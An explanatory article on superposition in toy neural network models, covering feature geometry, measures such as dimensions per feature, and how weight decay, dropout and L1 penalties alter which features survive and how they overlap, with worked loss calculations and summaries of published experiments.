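# How weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties change superposition in toy models

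## What is superposition, and how does the toy model show it?

In superposition, a neural network layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The layer turns its input into a list of m numbers, called activations, one from each neuron. If every property had its own neuron, or at least its own perpendicular direction in the m-dimensional space of activations, the layer could represent at most m properties. To represent more, it has to use directions that aren't all perpendicular, so reading one property also picks up a little of others.

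Superposition is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internals to work out what the network computes. In the easy case, a researcher could list everything a layer represents by going through its neurons one at a time. This doesn't work when the layer has superposition. How much superposition a network has depends partly on how it was trained, including on weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties, which engineers routinely add for other reasons. These are regularizers, which limit or disturb a network's weights or activations, usually to keep it from fitting accidents of its training data. Their effect on superposition is easiest to see in very small networks whose features the experimenter has chosen. Most later work starts from the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and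 at Harvard.

### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve at a certain angle. No stricter definition is universally accepted. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They write with the third in mind but concede that it is slightly circular. Their toy model avoids this problem because each feature is one coordinate of the input vector.

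The working assumption is that features correspond to directions. If feature i has the value x_i and the direction W_i, the activations are the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, and the dot product of the activations with W_i reads feature i back. At most m directions in m dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. Any further direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one of the others, so an active feature causes an error, called interference, in the readout of the features whose directions it overlaps.

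Interference stays tolerable for two reasons. First, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the overlaps between features can be small. Second, many features are sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs (few words in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King), so two features with overlapping directions seldom occur together.

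A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Polysemantic neurons are common. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. A short description captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons must put several features on at least one neuron.

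Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinate axes, while overlaps between directions do not. Rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again, which no rotation can do when features outnumber dimensions.

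Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Random initial weights can put two features on one neuron, and training can keep them there even when the layer has room for every feature. In language models, a neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may simply be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated this explanation from superposition in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They found more overlap between uses of the same word with different meanings than between different words with the same meaning. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

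Defining superposition without reference to neurons avoids this problem. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that every feature in a set overlap with at least one other, and that some decoder recover each feature's value to within a stated error. A small set of features can meet this definition by overlapping even when there are enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal, so one must also compare the number of recoverable features with the number of dimensions. Leaving neurons out of the definition matters especially for regularizers, because a penalty could align feature directions with neurons without changing the number of features, or it could eliminate features while the rest stay spread over many neurons. Someone who looked only at neurons would count the first as a reduction in superposition and miss the second.

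### The toy model

The network takes n features, squeezes them through m hidden neurons, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct them. Each input value x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1, so p is the frequency of the feature. In the basic version the features are independent and share one frequency. The computation has two steps:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

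Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, and b is a bias, one adjustable constant per output. The weights are "tied": the matrix W that writes features into the hidden layer also reads them out, so column W_i is the direction of feature i in both steps. Written out for a single feature, the output is

x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term inside the brackets is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training minimizes the average over inputs of

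L = Σ_i r_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where r_i is the importance of feature i, the weight of its error in the total. Frequency and importance are thus separate settings. A feature can be rare and costly to get wrong, or frequent and nearly irrelevant.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to write its loss as two competing terms. The first, a sum of r_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)², falls as the network represents more features. The second, a sum of r_j(W_i·W_j)² over all pairs of features, rises as their directions overlap. The gain from an extra feature never makes up for the interference, so the best solution keeps the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

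The ReLU changes the balance because it discards negative interference. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the output for another feature j is ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j), which is correctly zero whenever the two features' directions point away from each other. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it weakens the output for feature j when j is active. As features become rarer, nearly all nonzero inputs have only one active feature, so this case comes to dominate the loss.

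The smallest example has two features and one hidden neuron. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, W = [1, 0], or store both in exactly opposite directions as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1]. Shi and colleagues analyze this pair for features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU readout is right unless both features are active at once. It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as p falls toward 0. The best linear readout of the same neuron recovers half the variance at every p, so recovering both features well requires a nonlinear readout.

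With the toy model's own inputs one can find where the pair starts to pay. (The calculation is an illustration made for this purpose, not a published result.) Let the importances be 1 and r, with r no greater than 1. If the network drops the second feature, its best output for that feature is the constant mean p/2, and the loss is r(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the pair with zero bias, errors arise only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output then falls short by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, and the loss is (1 + r)p²/6. The pair has the lower loss when

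p < 4r / (2 + 5r)

The threshold is 4/7 (about 0.57) when the two features are equally important, and 0.16 when the second is one-tenth as important as the first. A less important feature therefore has to be rarer before storing it alongside a more important one reduces the loss. The two loss formulas cross at the threshold, so the better arrangement changes abruptly there.

Elhage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and checked it against trained networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. They found sharp boundaries between three regions, where the second feature is dropped, is in superposition, or has the dimension to itself. They call this a phase change, using the term loosely to mean a discontinuous change. Comparing solutions picked by hand can miss some. For the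 version without a bias, Shi and colleagues report an exact calculation by Tom McGrath that found another solution, in which two frequent, important features both have the weight 1/√2, so the network represents them identically.

### What training produces without a regularizer

The standard example uses five features of decreasing importance and two hidden dimensions, because the feature directions can then be drawn as arrows on a page. With dense inputs, where features are nearly always active, the model represents the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and does not represent the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the model represents all but the least important feature. The four arrows form two pairs pointing in opposite directions, with the pairs at right angles to each other. When each feature is absent from 90% of inputs, the model represents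 all five as a pentagon.

The pentagon produces a kind of error that the pairs avoid. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, while arrows two steps apart are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of about −0.81. One active feature therefore sends a weak positive signal to its two neighbours and a strong negative signal to the other two features. The ReLU removes only the negative signals. In the trained networks, slightly negative biases reduce the positive signals, and the arrows are slightly longer than 1 to make up for what the biases subtract from the active feature's own signal.

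Larger versions of the model behave similarly. With 20 features, 5 hidden neurons and importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next, the model again represents only the five most important features when inputs are dense. As inputs grow sparser, superposition begins among the less important features and reaches the most important ones last. A network with 80 features and 20 neurons showed much the same pattern.

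To isolate the geometry, Elhage and colleagues then made all features equally important and equally frequent, with 400 features and 30 neurons. The features formed small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group had a regular shape: antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons, or square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions). The pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity. A physical analogy explains the shapes. If represented features all have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimizing interference amounts to arranging mutually repelling points on a sphere, a variant of the Thomson problem about electrons. Because the groups are perpendicular, fewer features can interfere with any one feature at the same time.

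Making features unequal first distorts these shapes and then, if the difference is large enough, replaces them with others. In a pentagon of features with frequency 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon changed into two antipodal pairs and the rare feature was no longer represented. Near such a boundary, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the team had to train each network several times and keep the best. In any experiment with regularizers, the final arrangement can therefore change because the regularizer affects where training gets stuck, as well as because it changes the optimum.

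It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large networks. The team expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to generalize, but was much less sure about the geometry, which it thought was partly specific to the toy model. One reason for doubt is that the toy model's features are independent. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on word occurrences from real text and found that interference between correlated features can help. For example, "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas".

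### How to measure it

The strength of feature i is q_i = ‖W_i‖², the squared length of its vector W_i. It is near 1 if the network fully represents the feature and 0 if the network has dropped it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) counts the features with ‖W_i‖ above 1/2. This threshold works when lengths cluster near 0 and 1, as they did in that study.

The overlap between two features is the dot product W_i·W_j. The total overlap for feature i is the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction, Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i·W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The sum is zero when no other feature overlaps with feature i.

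If all n features have strength 1, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct features sum to at least n(n − m)/m, a bound from classical geometry that Shi and colleagues set out. The pentagon, with n = 5 and m = 2, meets this bound exactly, at 7.5. A regularizer can therefore bring total overlap below the bound only by weakening or removing features. If every feature stays at full strength, it can only redistribute the overlap or reduce any excess above the bound.

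Dimensions per feature, D* = m / Σ_i q_i, is the number of hidden neurons divided by the total strength of the features, which equals the sum of squared weights. In the picture of five features, D* is 1 for the two perpendicular arrows, 1/2 for the antipodal pairs and about 2/5 for the pentagon. In the experiment with 400 features, the curve of D* against sparsity had flat stretches at 1 and 1/2. The fraction of a dimension that a single feature occupies is D_i = q_i / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)², where the sum includes feature i itself. This fraction is 3/4 in a tetrahedron, 2/3 in a triangle, 1/2 in a pair, 2/5 in a pentagon and 3/8 in a square antiprism. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same quantity capacity.

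D* and D_i respond differently when the weights shrink. If every strength falls from 1 to 0.8 and no direction moves, D* rises by a quarter, as though the network had dropped features, while D_i does not change. When D* rises under a regularizer, the individual strengths should therefore be checked before the rise is interpreted as a loss of superposition.

### The three regularizers

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. For plain gradient descent this is the same, up to a constant factor, as adding the sum of squared weights to the loss:

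L + λ Σ_{k,i} W_ki²

where k runs over neurons, i over features, and λ sets the force of the penalty. It acts on weights only. In the toy model the sum equals Σ_i q_i, so weight decay puts a price on total feature strength. With adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, the penalty and the direct shrinkage are no longer equivalent, and experiments differ in which of them they use.

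Dropout acts on neurons, at random, and only during training:

h_k → s_k h_k / (1 − δ), with s_k = 0 with probability δ and s_k = 1 otherwise

The division by 1 − δ, usual in current software, keeps the average activation the same. After training all neurons stay on.

An L1 penalty adds absolute values to the loss, and it comes in two forms that are easy to confuse:

L + λ Σ_k |h_k| (on activations), or L + λ Σ_{k,i} |W_ki| (on weights)

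An L1 penalty on activations depends on the data, because a feature that is rarely active rarely adds to the penalty. An L1 penalty on weights applies to a connection whether or not anything passes through it.

Weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties differ in how they treat individual neurons. The plain toy model has no preferred axes, because rotating the hidden space, which replaces W with OW for a rotation matrix O, leaves WᵀW and every output unchanged. Whether a neuron is monosemantic therefore depends on which rotation training happens to reach. Weight decay doesn't change this, because rotation preserves the sum of squared weights. Dropout and L1 penalties do, because their effects depend on the axes. For example, a feature on a single neuron, with weights (1, 0), and a feature spread evenly over two, with weights (0.71, 0.71), both have a sum of squares of 1. Their sums of absolute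 values are 1 and 1.41, so an L1 penalty on the weights favors the single neuron.

A ReLU on the hidden layer also makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with this ReLU, using 10 features and 5 neurons. Neurons were monosemantic for dense inputs and became polysemantic as sparsity increased, and some networks had both kinds. Results about basis alignment, meaning how closely feature directions line up with single neurons, therefore depend on whether the network already had a hidden ReLU when the regularizer was added.

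### Sparse autoencoders and three strategies

In a real network, the columns W_i are unknown, so researchers estimate them from activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of one layer of the first. The SAE maps an activation vector h to a much longer list of nonnegative numbers a, most of them zero, and rebuilds h as a sum a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + … of directions v_i that it also learns. It is trained to rebuild h accurately with few active entries, often through an L1 penalty on a. This penalty does not change the network under study. If that network stores sparse features in overlapping directions, the v_i should approximate those directions, but an accurate rebuild does not prove that they do. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that split one feature of the network into several entries, and others that scored close to fully trained SAEs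 on several common tests even though their directions barely moved from their random starting values.

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a network's features for safety reasons. With such a list, a researcher could hope to show that certain kinds of harmful computation are absent, whereas testing can only show that none was found. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get the list.

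One approach is to train networks that have no superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations is enough to remove it in the toy models, but doing so in a language model could greatly reduce performance. Language models have some knowledge of people whose names appear less than once in a million words, and superposition makes room for features that rare. With the same number of neurons, a model without superposition would behave like a much smaller one.

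Another approach is to train the model as usual and decompose its activations afterwards, which is what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attempt. This doesn't hurt the model's performance, but the number of features to look for is unknown. For a large model, *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a data matrix of millions of neurons by billions of words, with a dictionary perhaps a thousand times wider than the layer. Decomposition also doesn't reduce superposition, because training has already fixed the amount.

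The last approach combines the other two by training the model to have somewhat less superposition and then decomposing what remains. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that removing a little superposition should barely reduce performance. Regularizers are the obvious candidates for the training step because they require no new architecture, and language models are already trained with weight decay.

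## Which features does weight decay remove?

Weight decay removes the features whose absence increases the network's error least, which in the toy model are those with the smallest product of frequency and importance. This rule is exact for a single feature when the penalty is a term in the loss, λ times the sum of squared weights. Many experiments instead use the AdamW optimizer, which shrinks weights differently. In those experiments, weight decay still removes rare features first, but the product of frequency and importance no longer predicts how many it removes.

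### One feature on its own

Take a network with one feature and no bias. (The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.) The network's output is qx, where q is the feature's strength, so the error is (1 − q)x. The feature is active with probability p, and x² averages 1/3 when x is uniform between 0 and 1. The squared weights of a feature sum to its strength, so weight decay adds λq. The total to minimize is

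p r (1 − q)² / 3 + λq

and the minimum lies at

q = max(0, 1 − 3λ / (2pr))

With importance r = 1 and λ = 0.01, the strengths are:

| Frequency p | Strength q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.015 or below | 0 |

The feature that is always active hardly changes, while the one that appears in 3% of inputs loses half its strength, because the penalty on a weight doesn't depend on how often the network uses it. Raising q slightly from zero raises the penalty at the rate λ and lowers the expected error at the rate 2pr/3, which is small if the feature is rare or its error has little importance in the loss. When pr is below 3λ/2, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so the best weight for the feature is zero.

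The formula depends on a feature's frequency and importance only through their product, pr, so a feature with frequency 0.3 and importance 0.1 ends up with the same strength as one with frequency 0.03 and importance 1. Rarity helps a feature enter superposition, but under weight decay it also reduces the feature's strength.

A bias changes these numbers only slightly. It lets the network output the feature's average value when the feature is weak, which replaces p/3 with p/3 − p²/4 in the formula. At p = 0.05, the strength falls from 0.70 to 0.69. If several features have perpendicular directions, the formula applies to each one separately.

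Weight decay can set weights exactly to zero in the toy model because the model's weights are tied. In ordinary regression, a squared penalty doesn't do this. As a weight w shrinks, the penalty λw² becomes negligible faster than the benefit, so some nonzero weight always lowers the total loss. With tied weights, the output depends on w² as well, so the benefit shrinks as fast as the penalty. In terms of feature strengths q_i, the penalty is λ Σ_i q_i. Since strengths are never negative, this is an L1 penalty on them, even though it is a squared penalty on the weights.

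The same effect appears without tied weights. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) covers the case where a coefficient β is the product of two parameters, u and v, each with a squared penalty. For a given β, u² + v² is smallest when u and v have equal size, where it equals 2|β|. Minimizing the squared penalties therefore amounts to putting an L1 penalty on β. A network with separate writing and reading weights can reach the same sparse solutions if decay acts on both.

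Linear networks offer a published relative of the one-feature formula. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that a linear network trained to reconstruct its input under a squared penalty learns the principal directions of the data, meaning the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The penalty shrinks the variances along these directions as probabilistic principal component analysis does, a statistical method that subtracts a constant noise level from each. The formula for q has the same form. Multiplied by pr/3, it becomes

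q · pr/3 = pr/3 − λ/2

so every surviving feature loses the same absolute amount, λ/2, and a feature with less than that to lose disappears.

### Two features and one neuron

A single feature can show how weight decay affects the loss, but superposition requires at least two features that compete for limited dimensions. Bertolotti (2024), in the blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, added a squared penalty to the case of two features and one hidden neuron. The post is informal, but it directly examines how weight decay moves the boundaries between dropping a feature and storing it in superposition. Bertolotti fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0 to 5, the penalty strength λ from 0 to 0.1, and sparsity over its full range. He trained networks across these settings and also compared the expected losses of four hand-picked solutions,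 which store neither feature, only the first, only the second, or both as an antipodal pair.

The expected losses below follow Bertolotti's set-up and can be worked out by hand, but the numbers are illustrations. Let the second feature have importance r. His network has no bias, so it always outputs zero for a dropped feature. As in the earlier comparison without decay, the pair makes errors only when both features are active.

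| Arrangement | Weights W | Expected error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | (0, 0) | (1 + r)p/3 | 0 |
| First feature only | (1, 0) | rp/3 | λ |
| Antipodal pair | (1, −1) | (1 + r)p²/6 | 2λ |

For two equally important features, the pair beats a single feature when λ is below p(1 − p)/3, and a single feature beats none when λ is below p/3. At p = 0.1 these thresholds are 0.030 and 0.033. As λ rises, the network therefore gives up superposition and then, almost immediately, gives up the remaining feature too. (Bertolotti's written formula averages the error over the two outputs, while his code sums it. The thresholds here follow the code, and averaging would halve them.)

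Without decay, making features rarer always helps the pair. With decay it helps only up to a point. The quantity p(1 − p)/3 is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/12, and it falls toward zero as features become very rare. For λ = 0.01 the totals are:

| Frequency p | Neither | One feature | Pair | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.177 | 0.103 | Pair |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.023 | Pair |
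| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.021 | Pair |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.020 | Neither |

At this λ, the pair has the lowest total loss for frequencies between about 0.03 and 0.97. Below that range, the two features almost never interfere because they are rarely active together, but they also appear so seldom that representing them reduces the error by less than their weights add to the penalty.

Unequal importance greatly narrows the range of feature frequencies at which representing both features is worthwhile. Suppose the second feature is one-tenth as important as the first. At λ = 0.01, representing both is not worthwhile at any frequency. At λ = 0.001, it is worthwhile only at frequencies between about 0.04 and 0.14. Above that range, the second feature interferes too much with the first, and below it, the second feature reduces the loss too little to justify the penalty on its weight. Weight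 decay therefore tends to remove the least important features from superposition first. These are also the first features to enter superposition as inputs grow sparser in a model trained without decay.

Bertolotti's trained networks roughly agree with this picture. As λ grows, superposition gives way to one feature or none, and the region with no features spreads from the sparse end. He notes that the trained diagram is noisy and doesn't match the theoretical one perfectly. Part of the mismatch arises because trained weights can take values between 0 and 1. At λ = p/3, storing a single feature at full strength gives the same loss as storing none, but the one-feature formula gives an optimal strength of 1/2, which has a lower loss than either. The feature disappears only at λ = 2p/3, twice the threshold for the hand-picked weights.

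Free weights also allow the solution Tom McGrath found, in which both features have the same positive weight. For two equally important features at p = 0.1, storing them in opposite directions remains best up to λ of about 0.045. From about 0.045 to about 0.072, the best network uses McGrath's solution, and above 0.072 it drops both features. Bertolotti colors his diagram by the sizes of the two weights and ignores their signs. A network that merges two features can therefore look the same in his diagram as one that stores them in opposite directions, although only the second can recover them separately.

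### A thousand features

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of weight decay in the toy model. They used weight decay to set the amount of superposition while studying how loss depends on network size. Their main series has n = 1,000 features and six widths m between 10 and 100. The frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, with 17 values of α from 0 (all features are equally frequent) to 2 (a few dominate). Each input has one active feature on average, and active values are uniform between 0 and 2. All features have the same importance, so the experiment tests the effect of frequency alone.

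The regularizer is a coefficient γ that runs from −1 to 1. For positive γ it is ordinary decay in AdamW: at each step every feature vector shrinks by the fraction ηγ, where η is the learning rate, the size of the optimizer's steps. For negative γ the rule is different:

W_i → W_i + η|γ| (1/‖W_i‖ − 1) W_i

A negative weight decay coefficient γ lengthens any vector shorter than 1 and shortens any vector longer than 1, so it pulls vectors towards unit length and is not a weak form of decay. For very short vectors, the pull has a constant direction and a nearly constant size, so it pushes a feature away from zero even when the data give no reason to represent it.

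When γ is negative, nearly all features have a norm above 1/2. As γ rises above zero, the fraction of features above that threshold falls to about m/n, or roughly one feature per hidden neuron. Mostly the frequent features remain, and the pattern holds across the values of α. A larger series with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024 showed the same contrast between γ = −1 and γ = 0.1, whether feature frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law.

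Liu and colleagues found that networks with γ near 0.5 came closest to the ideal of no superposition, in which the m most frequent features have perpendicular directions and all others are absent. They measured the distance from this ideal by comparing the learned WᵀW with the matrix that the ideal would produce. Weaker decay could leave some superposition, and stronger decay could suppress features for which the layer had a free dimension, which lost information without further reducing overlap.

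Once superposition is weak, the loss has a simple form. The network reconstructs the features it keeps almost perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. A dropped feature with frequency p_i then contributes p_i times the average of its squared active value, which is 4/3 for values uniform between 0 and 2:

L = (4/3) Σ p_i, summed over the dropped features

Liu and colleagues found that this estimate closely matches the measured loss for positive γ. The measured values are slightly higher because the kept features aren't exactly the most frequent ones. When α = 1, frequencies are so unequal that the 39 most frequent of 1,000 features account for about 57% of all activations. A network that keeps exactly those 39 has a loss of about 0.58, compared with 1.33 for a network that keeps none.

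The formula also shows how loss depends on layer width. If α is above 1 and the network keeps the m most frequent features, the summed frequency of the rest falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1) while m is much smaller than n. At α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 29%. The networks closest to the ideal followed this rule. In networks that keep every feature, the loss comes from overlaps instead and depends on width differently.

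### What the sweep leaves open

The ten values of γ are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so the two nearest to zero are about −0.11 and 0.11. The series from strong to weak superposition combines two interventions, a pull towards unit length and weight decay, but has no run at zero, where the network would have neither. Some of the fall from nearly all features to about m may come from removing the pull towards unit length, so the fall can't be attributed to decay alone.

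The missing baseline matters because toy models can drop features without weight decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained models on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active per input. Even when all features had the same frequency and importance, narrow layers split them into two groups, one with norms near zero and one with norms of order 1. The represented features still outnumbered the neurons. In wide enough layers, every feature had a substantial norm. When frequencies differed, the rarest features were the last to gain one.

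Guo and colleagues explain why a model leaves out some features without relying on a weight penalty. Dropping a feature increases the loss by an amount that depends on the feature's frequency but not on the layer's width. Representing it creates interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. Below a critical width, the interference adds more loss than dropping some features would, so the model leaves them out. The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features per input.

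A rare feature may therefore be missing because of decay or because the layer is too narrow. Widening the layer is one way to tell which. If the layer was too narrow, extra neurons should allow the feature to be represented. If decay removed the feature, they may make no difference, because the one-feature threshold, pr = 3λ/2, doesn't depend on the layer's width, m. Liu and colleagues observed this second pattern in their experiment under the strongest decay. With α above 1 and γ near 1, the number of represented features could fall below m, or fail to rise as the layer widened.

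A run at γ = 0 would settle whether decay caused the feature losses, but that baseline is missing, and the critical width gives only a rough substitute. With n = 1,000 and E = 1, E log(n/E) is about 7, and the narrowest layer that Liu and colleagues trained had 10 neurons. Equally frequent features should therefore all fit without decay, which suggests that decay caused most of the feature losses at positive γ. This is only suggestive, because Guo and colleagues derived the expression for many active features per input and found that unequal frequencies raise the critical width.

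### Why AdamW's decay is not on the scale of λ

Liu and colleagues' γ and the one-feature formula's λ are both called weight decay, but a value of 0.1 means something quite different in each. With plain gradient descent, they differ only by a factor of two. The penalty λw² has the gradient 2λw, so shrinking each weight by ηγw per step corresponds to λ = γ/2. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) states that the match is exact for stochastic gradient descent, which uses the gradient of a random batch of inputs at each step.

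Adam, by contrast, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that if the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large typical gradients shrink relatively less. Their variant, AdamW, decouples the shrinkage from this rescaling, so every weight shrinks at the same rate.

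AdamW's weight decay also changes the problem that the optimizer solves. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved a result for training in which every step uses the whole data set. Under mild conditions on the learning rate, if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that meets the standard conditions for minimizing the original loss while keeping every weight at or below 1/γ in absolute value. This problem doesn't include a penalty on the sum of squared weights. *Cautious Weight Decay* describes AdamW similarly but adds that convergence remains unproved.

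In the toy model, the limit of 1/γ excludes nothing as long as γ is below 1, because a feature of unit length has no weight larger than 1. The lone feature again serves as an illustration, this time of how much the two penalties differ. Its gradient is proportional to pr, but Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which is also proportional to pr when every step uses the whole data set, so frequency and importance cancel. Adam raises the weight by about η per step and decay lowers it by ηγw, so the weight grows until the feature reaches full strength. With γ = 0.01, the feature ends at q = 1 for any frequency above zero, whereas with a penalty of λ = 0.01 in the loss, it disappears at p = 0.015.

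Liu and colleagues measured feature lengths clustered near 0 and 1, which fit AdamW better than a penalty in the loss. For features without interference, a squared penalty would instead produce strengths throughout that range. With α = 1, the formula gives a q that falls linearly with rank until it reaches zero. But Xie and Li's result doesn't by itself explain why any features vanish, since the limit of 1/γ was never below 1 in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

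Random batches partly explain why weight decay removes rare features. A rare feature is absent from many batches, so its average gradient is smaller than its typical gradient when it does appear, and Adam's average step falls below η. For a lone feature with B inputs per batch, the average step is about η/√(1 + 1.8/(pB)), if we treat Adam's running averages as exact. Liu and colleagues used B = 2,048. With α = 1 and γ = 1, the estimate puts features beyond about rank 456 below the norm of 1/2 that counts as represented. With γ = 0.11, it puts none below that norm. Far fewer features survived strong decay in the actual networks, so interference must account for much of the removal. Other features may leak into a rare feature's output and add noise to its gradient, which would lower Adam's average step further. Alternatively, decay may steer training towards a different solution, because a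 feature's gradient also vanishes when its length is zero. The published runs don't distinguish between these explanations.

Under AdamW, the importance of a feature that doesn't overlap with others has no effect on whether weight decay removes it. Multiplying the feature's loss by ten multiplies both its average gradient and its typical gradient by ten, so the ratio that AdamW uses to set the update stays the same. Importance can still matter when features overlap, because one feature's weights then receive gradients from the errors of others. When weight decay is a penalty in the loss, frequency times importance reliably predicts which features it removes. For AdamW, the experiments support the effect of frequency, but the effect of importance still needs a separate test.

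### Did the original toy models use weight decay?

Comparisons with the original toy models assume that those models had no regularizer, which may not be strictly true. The web tutorial *Demonstrating Superposition*, which rebuilds the five-feature model in C, reports that *Toy Models of Superposition* specifies no regularization but that its accompanying notebook uses an optimizer with weight decay. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't include the weight decay value, which would be 0.01 if the notebook uses the default for PyTorch's AdamW.

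Decay of that size would probably have had little effect. Xie and Li's result implies that it limits each weight to 100, far above anything the model needs. It could still shrink weights that receive almost no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001, for example, such a weight would lose about 10% of its size over 10,000 steps. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the learning rate and the decay were both much larger, so even the smallest positive γ would shrink such a weight by a factor of more than 50,000 over a full run.

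The tutorial also reports a more direct check, in which the model was trained by plain gradient descent without the penalty and still produced the pentagon once the learning rate was suitable. The best-known picture of superposition therefore doesn't depend on weight decay. Later copies of the model don't settle what the original used, because their settings are chosen separately. For example, *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive browser version, uses AdamW with a decay of 0.0001.

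## How does weight decay rearrange the features that remain?

Weight decay changes the angles between feature directions only indirectly. The penalty λ Σ_i q_i sums the squared lengths of the feature vectors and has no term for their overlaps, so rotating one vector relative to another doesn't change the penalty. But decay changes which features are represented and how long their vectors are, so a different arrangement may give the lowest error. Independent features end up overlapping less, while features that tend to occur together can overlap more.

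### Independent features

The lower bound on total squared overlap, n(n − m)/m for n full-strength features, also limits how small the largest overlap can be. Dividing it by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible average, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is therefore at least

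κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

With 1,000 vectors in 39 dimensions, κ is 0.157, so at least one pair is at least 9 degrees from perpendicular. When ν is much larger than m, κ is close to 1/√m, and adding more features barely raises it.

Vectors reach the bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount. Liu and colleagues note that this is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors in m dimensions, which is 3 in a plane and 780 in 39 dimensions. Three vectors at 120 degrees reach the bound, with overlaps of −1/2. The five vectors of a pentagon exceed the limit for a plane, and their largest overlap has size 0.81, above the bound of 0.61. The bound also counts negative overlaps, which the ReLU can discard. Antipodal pairs avoid positive overlaps, but only for up to 2m features.

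Liu and colleagues compared this bound with their networks in strong superposition, trained with negative γ. The feature vectors fell into two groups, with lengths slightly above 1 for the most frequent features and slightly below 1 for the rarer ones. In a network with m neurons, the longer group contained about m²/2 features, or 50 for 10 neurons and 760 for 39. The mean squared overlap within this group was close to κ², and in most networks the overlaps varied less from pair to pair than those of random vectors. The exceptions were networks whose features had very unequal frequencies, where the most frequent features seem to take up more of the space.

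The rarer features overlapped more. In some networks their mean squared overlap was near 1 and barely fell as the layer widened. Liu and colleagues suggest that training squeezes rare features into a narrow range of directions, away from the frequent ones. Large overlaps between rare features add little to the average loss because they cause errors only when one of those features is active. Liu and colleagues think the division into two groups is oversimplified and a feature's share of the space may shrink gradually as its frequency falls. The lengths cluster around 1 partly because negative γ pulls them there.

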